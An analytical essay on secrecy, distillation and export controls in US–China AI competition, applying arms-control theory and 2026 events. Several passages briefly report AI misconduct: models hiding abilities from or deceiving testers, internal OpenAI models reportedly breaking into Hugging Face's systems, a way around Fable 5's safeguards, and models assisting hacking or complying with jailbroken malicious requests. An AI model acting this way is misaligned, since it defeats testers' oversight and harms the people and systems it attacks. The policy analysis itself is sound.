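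A state can also show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical details. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recommends a similar approach but notes that it is hard to judge how much to reveal.

### Four cases in AI

A government that wants to use a newly discovered software flaw has a strong reason to hide it, because attacks that depend on the flaw stop working once the software's maker learns of it and ships a patch. A model that finds flaws is much easier to announce, because its owner can use it to find another flaw when one is patched. Anthropic did roughly this when it announced Mythos.

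Green and Long's test fits training methods less well, because a rival that learns about a method will probably use it too. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk of technology spreading in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long. A developer can release a model and keep its training method secret, but rivals still learn that the approach works, as DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 showed. If the whole advantage lies in the method, the developer has a reason to hide the model as well.

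Owners can't hide large data centres for long because the sites need land, builders and a great deal of electricity. Competitors also need a long time to match them, particularly China, which has far less access to advanced chips. An owner therefore loses little by announcing a data centre and may discourage a competitor. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that states sometimes reveal a weapon so that competitors spend money on countermeasures to something they only partly understand. A government could talk up a data centre for the same reason.

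Governments and companies have the strongest reason to stay silent when they lead in automated AI research. If such a lead grows by itself, nothing else they have could replace it. A rival that found out early could copy the approach, steal the weights, start a crash programme or even attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post that applies Fearon's theory, argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. The post attributes this risk mainly to the difficulty of making promises that the other side can rely on, but hidden capabilities add to it.

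OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies have all said that their own models speed up their research, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. These statements probably help attract investors and staff, and they reveal little because they leave out the methods. If Green and Long's reasoning carries over to AI, developers will probably say less about the speed-up as it gets closer to deciding the race, and outsiders will know less about it just as it becomes more important.

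### How missing rules favour silence

No government has to notify another when a company on its territory starts a large training run, finishes a model it does not plan to release, or gets a dangerous result. Suppose an American developer finds that a new training method makes its model hide abilities from testers. A warning could stop Chinese developers from making the same mistake, which would make Americans safer too. But it would also reveal roughly how far the company had got and what kind of method it was using. Hackers would know which company to target, and officials in Beijing might fear that the United States was about to pull far ahead. The company can avoid these risks by keeping quiet, which breaks no international rule.

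A mutual duty to report such results would give the American company Chinese warnings in return for its own. It would also make silence a better sign that a rival has nothing to report. At present, a government that hears nothing can't tell whether its rival is hiding a result, and if it later discovers one, it can't accuse the rival of breaking an agreement. With a duty in place, hiding a result would be a breach, and the other government could respond if it found out.

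Fearon's argument about easily made announcements also applies to these reports. A government would have little reason to believe the reports unless it had some chance of catching a false one, so a reporting duty would depend on inspections or other checks. Even if the reports were unreliable, the duty might still help prevent accidents, because a developer has less to gain from lying when it warns others about a dangerous method than when it describes its best model.

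### Who is in the dark

Much of the secrecy around AI would exist without any rivalry between countries. An American developer's closest competitors are mostly other American developers, so it would protect its training methods even if China had no AI industry. An agreement between governments could leave this trade secrecy largely alone, because neither the American nor the Chinese government needs to know a company's training methods to learn that a dangerous training run is under way.

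Companies can also know things that their own governments don't. When the White House imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it cited a way around Fable's safeguards. In *AI #173*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, Mowshowitz says he thinks officials overreacted, because older models could easily find the same software weaknesses. He also reports that officials had heard about the problem from Amazon, which means the government relied on another company to learn what a leading American model would do.

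This kind of ignorance matters in negotiations, because officials can't offer to disclose a model they have never heard of. Green and Long describe a similar problem in classified war games, where players without clearance for a secret weapon have to trust that it exists and will work. One American wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Chinese companies may be less able to hide advances from their government. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec said in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* that Alibaba and Tencent work under significant government oversight.

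Foreign observers can't easily tell trade secrets from state secrets. When an American company withholds a model, for example, a Chinese official doesn't know whether the company is protecting its profits, following government orders or still testing the model.

### Models that the public cannot use

The public sometimes learns by accident that a company has a better model than the ones it sells. A leak revealed Mythos while Anthropic was still keeping it internal, shortly before the company announced it, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #162*. Within weeks, people from an online forum had gained access without permission, according to his *AI #165*. Internal models can also affect outsiders directly. In July 2026, OpenAI models being used internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, according to his *AI #178*.

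In other cases, a company or its partners publish an unreleased model's results. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* reports that an internal OpenAI model solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in August. On 6 November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Its system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, the start-up disclosed the result only when the model was close to release, which gave it time to show the proof to specialists.

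These cases show that the best public model is often not the best model that exists. They are weaker evidence of a large hidden lead, because Anthropic had let an outside start-up use its model before release and OpenAI had advertised what its model could do. Both companies showed their results but kept their methods secret, roughly as the United States did with stealth aircraft.

### Copying and theft

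Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, gives developers another reason to keep a model internal. Collecting those answers requires access to the model, so a company that never offers it to outsiders prevents nearly all distillation, though someone could still steal the weights and get the whole model.

American companies restrict access by region, but US agencies say Chinese developers get round this. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which disguise where requests come from. The agencies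 say the companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and switch routes automatically when an American provider blocks one.

China's Commerce Ministry called the US distillation accusations groundless. It said distillation was a common and neutral technique and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In July, Beijing had already accused American developers of training on Chinese examples, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. The state-run Global Times objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the Americans had provided no evidence.

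The agencies list which models each company copied and roughly when, but some of the dates look wrong. They include GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. DeepSeek might have used it for a later version of V3, but that would not fit the stated period. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot would have had to work very fast. These problems make it hard to rely on the agencies' account for how much of China's progress comes from copying. The general accusation could still be true, and it would be surprising if nobody in China were distilling American models.

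The agencies' advice to American companies may further obscure what American models can do. They recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. Providers can also send these users to weaker models without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). These measures may well protect the models, but they could also mislead a Chinese researcher who was only trying to measure an American model through the same channels.

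### People as secrets

China has restricted travel by AI experts to keep their knowledge from leaving the country. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad (The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). China had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and executives of state companies, but it was unusual to include private companies. The government later extended the travel restrictions to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026).

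Both reports rely on anonymous sources, and it is unclear how many people the rules cover. Separate public rules took effect on 15 September. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that they allow exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security. Travel limits may slow leaks, but they also reduce the informal contact through which researchers in the two countries learn what worries the other side.

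### What pushes towards openness

Chinese developers nevertheless give away some of their best work. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July and eleven days later posted its weights for anyone to download, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026). Any foreign government can now test K3 for as long as it likes, which Beijing can't do with Mythos. DeepSeek publishes technical reports on its models, and in April it admitted that V4 trailed the best American systems by several months, so it isn't only trying to look strong.

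Investors also want to see progress. According to Mowshowitz's newsletters, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in the spring and DeepSeek raised $7.5 billion in June. Companies that ask for this much money have to show results, and they also need customers, who can't buy a secret model.

Political leaders like to say their country is ahead. On the day that the American agencies warned about distillation, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The same day, CISA's acting director warned that distillation threatened to close the gap. Bessent was praising American strength and CISA wanted companies to tighten their security, so Chinese officials would be unwise to treat either statement as a measurement of the gap.

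Outsiders can't tell from public evidence how much either country is hiding, because they can't count models that nobody has leaked, advertised or misused. Perez told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, and that the real gap between the two countries may therefore be smaller or larger than it appears.

### Estimates of the American lead

Published estimates of the American lead in 2026 range from three to 18 months. The most detailed comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared open-weight models with closed ones, as Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 465*. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, gave an estimate at a Harvard forum in October (The Harvard Crimson, *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn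 of Narrowing Gap in AI Development*, 2026). The table also includes figures from DeepSeek and the research group Epoch AI, which The Cipher Brief reports, and President Trump's claim from September.

| Who made the estimate | American lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 3–6 months | Its own report on V4 |
| UK AISI | 4–7 months | Hacking tests; best open models against closed ones |
| Jake Sullivan | About 6 months | Overall judgement |
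| Epoch AI | About 7 months | Broader comparison of models |
| CAISI | About 8 months | V4 on hacking, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning |
| President Trump | 12–18 months | None given |

CAISI and UK AISI both measure the lag by finding an older model that performs about as well as the newer one. CAISI placed V4 Pro near GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier, while DeepSeek had presented V4 as roughly equal to much newer American models. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. According to a comment in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, two of the tests with the largest gaps were private to CAISI. DeepSeek may have tuned V4 to do well on public tests, which would explain its weaker results on private ones. CAISI, which is part of the US government, may instead have favored American models,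 and nobody else can run its private tests to check.

Sources disagree on how the gap between American and Chinese models is changing. The Decoder contrasts CAISI's finding that it is widening with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which it has stayed fairly steady. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025, but it did not compare countries.

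Whether China appears to be catching up with the United States in AI depends partly on which task is tested and when, as results for the Chinese model Kimi K3 show. It beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see) in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed well below the best recent models in early hacking tests. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world in July, but it had fallen to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

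Estimates of the lag between American and Chinese models compare release dates, so secrecy adds an error that better tests of public models can't remove. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good model in October and releases it at once. The public sees a lag of three months, but the real lag is nine. If the Chinese company had finished in March and waited until October to release its model, the public would still see a lag of three months, but the real lag would be two.

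Even a perfect estimate of a country's AI models would not measure its military power. The Cipher Brief argues that a lead of a few months matters little to armed forces that need years to absorb AI, and that deploying a good enough model faster may bring more gains than having a better one. This seems right for weapons and planning systems, but less convincing for a tool that can find flaws in an enemy's network soon after being switched on.

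### The missile gap

Cautious officials tend to assume the worst about a rival they can't see. Based on these estimates, a cautious American official would plan for a lead of three months and a cautious Chinese official for a lag of eighteen, so both would want to speed up. In negotiations, the same uncertainty can instead lead each side to assume the best, as in Fearon's example. Trump may think his lead is too big to trade away, while Chinese negotiators who believe they are three months behind may see no reason to accept second place.

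In the late 1950s, the United States wrongly believed it was behind the Soviet Union in missiles and built quickly to close this "missile gap", which was a costly error. Soviet secrecy was hiding weakness, and it probably left the Soviet Union worse off by encouraging the American build-up.

Satellite photographs did much to correct the American estimate of Soviet missile strength in 1961. The truth would have reassured the United States, but Soviet leaders could not safely reveal it because they would have been admitting that they were behind. AI would be harder to check from photographs, which can show the size of a data centre but not what its models can do. More information would not always reassure the American and Chinese governments either, since rivals who learn that they are nearly equal may take greater risks.

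### When secrecy helps

Some methods are dangerous enough that fewer people should have them. K3 helped testers develop software exploits and carry out hacking operations without objecting, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot can't recall K3, whereas Anthropic can cut off a customer it catches misusing Mythos.

Withholding a model may also slow the spread of its most dangerous abilities. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is much weaker at hacking than its other results would predict. If K3 learned partly from the answers that American companies' models give ordinary users, it would have picked up less of what those companies restrict. But UK AISI's estimate implies that open models have been reaching a given level of hacking ability only four to seven months after closed models. A software company can patch many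 flaws in that time, but a water utility probably can't replace its old control systems.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker when a developer has found a danger in its own model. The developer can warn others that the model deceived its testers without publishing the training method, although the warning will still reveal something. Secrecy also means that fewer people look for problems. Amazon could report a weakness in Fable 5 because it had access to the model. If Anthropic had kept the model entirely to itself, its own staff would have had to find the problem. Holmes makes a similar point about weapons, which tend to perform badly if their users never practise with them under realistic conditions.

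## Export controls in place of shared rules

A treaty could cap the compute that each country uses to train AI models. The United States already limits China's compute without one, by controlling who may buy advanced chips and the machines that make them. These export controls require neither China's agreement nor inspections of Chinese laboratories. But they don't limit American developers, and they give Chinese officials a reason to see American concern about AI safety as a pretext for keeping China behind.

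### From chips to remote access

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) amended the equipment rules a year later. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced a further package, whose stated aim was to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI.

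*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a clear long-term expansion of US export controls that came "in fits and starts". China has also added controls of its own.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad US controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Tighter US rules on tools, and on chips sold in other countries "for an entity" based in China |
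| December 2024 | More US controls on chipmaking; Chinese ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States |
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce |
| September 2025 | US Affiliates Rule on subsidiaries of restricted companies, suspended in November |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case US licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China |
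| October 2026 | Chinese draft controls on 23 AI technologies |
| November 2026 | US licences for large-scale remote access, and for chips going to five more countries |

### How a licensed sale works

The most advanced chips that China may buy under licence are the H200 and rough equivalents such as AMD's MI325X. President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow these sales in exchange for 25% of the proceeds, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse licence applications for these chips. Under a rule in force since 15 January, BIS and other agencies judge each application separately (Federal Register, 2026).

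The rule sets a ceiling on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines how many operations a chip performs each second with how precise they are. The chip must score below 21,000, and a second limit applies to how fast it can move data to and from memory. An exporter whose chip qualifies must also certify several things:

- The sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
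- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to customers in the United States.
- The buyer will screen its own customers and keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment before it leaves the country.

If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, Chinese customers could receive up to 500,000. The limit rises as Americans buy more, so it protects the American advantage without stopping China's compute from growing. A safety agreement would probably need a fixed cap instead.

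The laboratory test also gives the government a way to collect its money, because chips made abroad have to enter the United States for testing. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) explains that a 25% tariff would presumably apply when they enter.

A laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than the licence allows, but it can't tell where the chip will be a year later. The exporter has to list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places, but after delivery much depends on the buyer's own screening.

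### Smuggling and rented computing

Chinese developers have been able to get around the controls mainly by smuggling chips into China or renting computing time on chips abroad. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper arguing for stricter controls, cites examples of both. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

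Renting chips was attractive because it seemed to be legal. BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export, since the seller sent the customer no chips, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Chinese companies had little reason to smuggle chips they could rent, though some of the imported chips probably went on to China.

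On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026) released an interim rule meant to stop companies from evading the controls by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives companies based in China or about 20 other restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP.

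That is roughly the power of 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s would need a little over a year to reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The BIS limit therefore allows a good deal of ordinary business and research but leaves little room for training a frontier model.

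The rule also covers chips that are already installed. The owner of a data centre in Brazil that had served only local customers would need authorisation to take on a large Chinese one, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, which helps online shops and social media companies.

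Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't tell them, BIS will presume that the suppliers knew about the restricted use, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Suppliers must also check any intermediary that rents the chips and trains a model for a Chinese company.

Separately, suppliers now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. The rule also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule, including its general licensing requirement for exports of model weights. Washington can still restrict particular models, as it did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

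A Chinese company could perhaps still avoid the controls by renting smaller amounts of capacity from several unconnected operators, because BIS adds together only the capacity of data centres that operate as one system. That would be awkward for one large training run but much easier for serving a finished model to users. Smuggling also becomes more attractive when renting gets harder.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. BIS maintains that its 2023 wording, "for an entity", already covered chips abroad if a Chinese company bought them or used most of their capacity remotely. It wants companies that broke this rule to report themselves, though a foreign data centre that bought its chips in good faith would have fair grounds to object. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access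 Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The House of Representatives passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as a way to protect America's lead in the AI race (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). In that statement, he did not mention the safety of the models that American companies train on the same chips.

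### China's controls and the American coalition

China can restrict exports too, and its position is strongest in materials. It accounts for around 60% of rare earth mining, 90% of processing and 94% of permanent magnet manufacturing, according to Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration*. In December 2024, Beijing banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States in response to American chip restrictions. It later introduced wider controls on rare earths, lithium-ion batteries and graphite, but has suspended them until 10 January 2027.

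On 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A foreign customer could therefore keep using a restricted model that runs in China. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

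The ministry said one of its aims was to prevent misuse, which is also one of the American arguments for withholding Mythos. If both governments think some AI technology is too dangerous to export freely, they could in principle compare their export control lists. For now, each decides alone what to restrict, and each is likely to see the other's list as an economic weapon.

On 15 November, the day BIS released its rule, the United States also signed the San Francisco Declaration under Pax Silica, the supply chain coalition it leads. The other signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories agree that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential to their economic security. They also plan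 working groups, whose proposed subjects include supply chains, AI adoption and security.

The signatories reaffirmed that they would cooperate on enforcing their "respective policies", so each government still writes its own rules. Jacob Helberg, the American under-secretary who convened the meeting, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign as well a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The Netherlands would matter a great deal because the Dutch company ASML makes some of the most important chipmaking machines.

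Membership does not guarantee access to American chips. Singapore signed the Declaration the same day BIS announced a licence requirement for advanced chips going there. BIS imposed the requirement because it judged that Singapore and four other countries had a higher than normal risk of diversion. The United Arab Emirates also needs licences, except for deals that involve only preapproved entities. Chip designers based in Israel can't qualify as "authorized" under the new rule, which could disrupt their production. Washington doesn't fully trust its own coalition to keep chips away from China, so it would presumably want much stronger checks in an agreement with China.

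When the State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025, it said the coalition was not meant to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). But *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's state-run Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle" and accuses them of blockading the AI supply chain in the name of security.

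### How large the compute gap is

China has much less compute than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

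Anthropic cites two broader comparisons. According to one analysis, Huawei's production will equal 4% of Nvidia's total processing performance in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls. These figures measure different things (one site, a year's production and a whole country under a policy that did not yet exist), but the gap is more than ten to one in each case.

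It is harder to say how much of this gap the controls created. Nvidia and its suppliers were already ahead before October 2022, and China would have had to catch up even if it could have bought every machine it wanted. But without the controls, Chinese developers could have bought the American chips, so the controls probably explain more of the gap in the chips China can use than in the chips it can make.

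Published estimates put Chinese developers only three to 18 months behind, despite their having much less compute. Anthropic attributes the small gap mainly to smuggling, rented computing and distillation, along with Chinese talent. If Anthropic is right, the November rule should leave Chinese models further behind in 2027. If the gap stays about the same even though the rule works, compute matters less than Anthropic thinks, or Chinese developers have become better at using the compute they have.

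DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips gives some support to the second possibility. In December 2026 the company said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). It also published the software that makes this possible, which should make it easier for other companies to switch. But this evidence is only about running a finished model. Training a new frontier model is harder for Huawei's chips because thousands of them have to work closely together for weeks or months.

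### The case for holding a lead

Anthropic's paper gives the fullest argument that controls could lead to better rules. Its premise is that Chinese laboratories have enough people, data and energy but not enough compute. More compute also lets developers run more experiments and find better algorithms, so an advantage can grow. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the gaps in its controls and stopped distillation.

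Such a lead would give democracies time to set rules for the most capable systems before China had them. It would also reduce the pressure on companies to skip safety tests. Anthropic fears that in a close race, governments would avoid regulating and companies would release models too quickly. The company also expects talks with Beijing to go best when the United States is far ahead, because China would then have more reason to cooperate.

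Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. CAISI found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These findings support the view that it matters which country is ahead, although the DeepSeek model is now old.

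Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would profit from the policy it recommends. The formal models of the race still give its reasoning some support, because in them a clear leader can be more cautious. But in Roussel and colleagues' model the laggard may then keep racing, so a larger American lead might make American companies more careful and Chinese ones less so.

The argument's biggest weakness is that a lead only gives the United States the option of being careful. The lead Trump claimed in September already overlaps with the range Anthropic wants, yet he refused to slow down. A different president might use the time differently, but without a domestic rule that ties extra time to extra safety work, companies can use the whole lead to go faster.

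### What the controls cost

Critics often object that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing was already trying, since the Made in China 2025 strategy and the national chip investment fund both predate the controls. It also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the effect of supplying restricted American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the worry that imports would slow China's efforts at self-sufficiency.

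These are good reasons to doubt that China would have relied on American chips forever, but they are less convincing about when it would have stopped. A government can fund chip factories for years while its AI companies keep buying Nvidia's chips, because those chips are better and the software already works with them. Export controls take that choice away, so a company such as DeepSeek has to do the tedious work of adapting its models to Huawei's chips. Washington can reduce the pressure to switch by allowing H200 sales while restricting better chips, but this also gives China more compute.

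If Huawei eventually makes enough good chips, the controls will lose most of their effect, and the United States will have no agreement to rely on instead. Even on the figures Anthropic cites, this seems unlikely in the next year or two. The risk could be acceptable if the controls are meant to cover a short and dangerous period, but not if they are meant to last for decades.

Export controls may also make a future treaty harder to verify, a drawback that has received less attention. Compute is one of the few things that inspectors might be able to count, but a Chinese laboratory that uses smuggled chips or hidden rentals has a strong reason to conceal how much compute it has, and its government has a reason to help. The longer the controls last, the more of China's compute may be hidden, and an honest first declaration under a treaty would mean admitting to the evasion.

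The export controls have reduced goodwill, though it is hard to measure by how much. Chinese officials object to them in nearly every discussion of AI governance, and the controls make the security dilemma worse. But China would have reasons to distrust an American safety proposal even without the controls, and it agreed to hold AI talks while they were in force. The controls seem to have made a deal harder to reach but not impossible.

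### Controls as a bargaining chip

Washington has shown that it will bargain over export controls. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any company at least half owned by them. It suspended this Affiliates Rule for a year after trade negotiations with China, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027, the date to which China has suspended its rare earth controls. The matching dates strongly suggest that each side is holding back its controls as long as the other does.

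That bargain is about trade, and the two governments have kept chip controls out of their AI talks. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Bessent said before the November summit in Shenzhen that the two sides would work on ways to warn each other about safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems. His department and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the remote-access rule, which took effect on the day Trump and Xi were due to meet.

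Keeping export controls out of the safety dialogue protects those modest talks from a dispute that could easily end them. It also prevents the United States from offering compute, its strongest incentive. Beijing might accept some limits on its developers in return for compute, but it has little reason to do so for a hotline and some test methods.

Rented computing would probably be easier to offer in an agreement than chips. If the agreement collapsed, chips already delivered to China would stay there, while a data centre in Malaysia could cut off a Chinese customer the same day. BIS could license access above the threshold for companies that reported their large training runs and let outsiders test the resulting models. Chinese companies would dislike depending on a service that Washington could switch off, though several were renting on a large scale before November.

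American politics may be the harder obstacle. Moolenaar says the most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", and members of Congress who agree would see such a deal as selling national security. Their objection would be reasonable if China gave only promises in return. The United States would also have to choose between keeping as large a lead as possible and getting safety commitments, because trading away many of its controls would shrink that lead.

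## How compliance could be checked

Washington would gain little from a deal that gave China more compute in return for safety commitments unless it could tell whether Chinese developers were keeping them. Beijing would want the same assurance about American developers. Concern about secrecy may help explain the lack of such deals, which people often blame on distrust. A government can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but it may refuse because of what else they would see.

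### Inspections that reveal too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models arms control between a state that might secretly build weapons and another that wants to prevent it. An agreement can hold if monitoring deters cheating. But if monitoring also reveals the other state's military weaknesses, the monitoring state may do better to exploit them than to honor the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

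Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat in secret when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The symbols have these meanings:

- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period;
- τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded;
- *S* is the most that the other side can offer as a reward for compliance;
- *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if the other side caught and punished it;
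- *k* is the cost of the effort.

The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain. Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 0.5. If a secret effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect at least 39% of unsuccessful efforts. If the chance of success is 20%, the required rate rises to 94%. A fast-moving technology such as AI therefore needs much better monitoring.

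Spies and satellites can sometimes detect violations at the required rate without the other side's help. If they can't, the state under suspicion has to allow inspections, and how much it risks by doing so depends on which other secrets it keeps in the same places. In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

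Coe and Vaynman find this pattern between the world wars, when the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, and spies could easily see them under construction. A factory that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. AI is more like aircraft than battleships because the same chips serve civilian and military users.

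### Four precedents

The Baruch Plan of 1946 fits the theory least well. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to put atomic energy under an international authority whose punishments no country could veto. The Soviet Union replied that a ban on the bomb should come first. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* reports that Soviet diplomats worried about seeming to oppose all verification. In November, Stalin approved a counterproposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

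On 31 December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission voted ten to none to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to the Department of Energy's *International Control*, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947. Better inspection methods would probably not have saved it. Stalin had started a crash programme in August 1945 to build a bomb, and his diplomat Andrei Gromyko later said he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. China's fear of being held in second place is somewhat similar, and inspections can't remove it.

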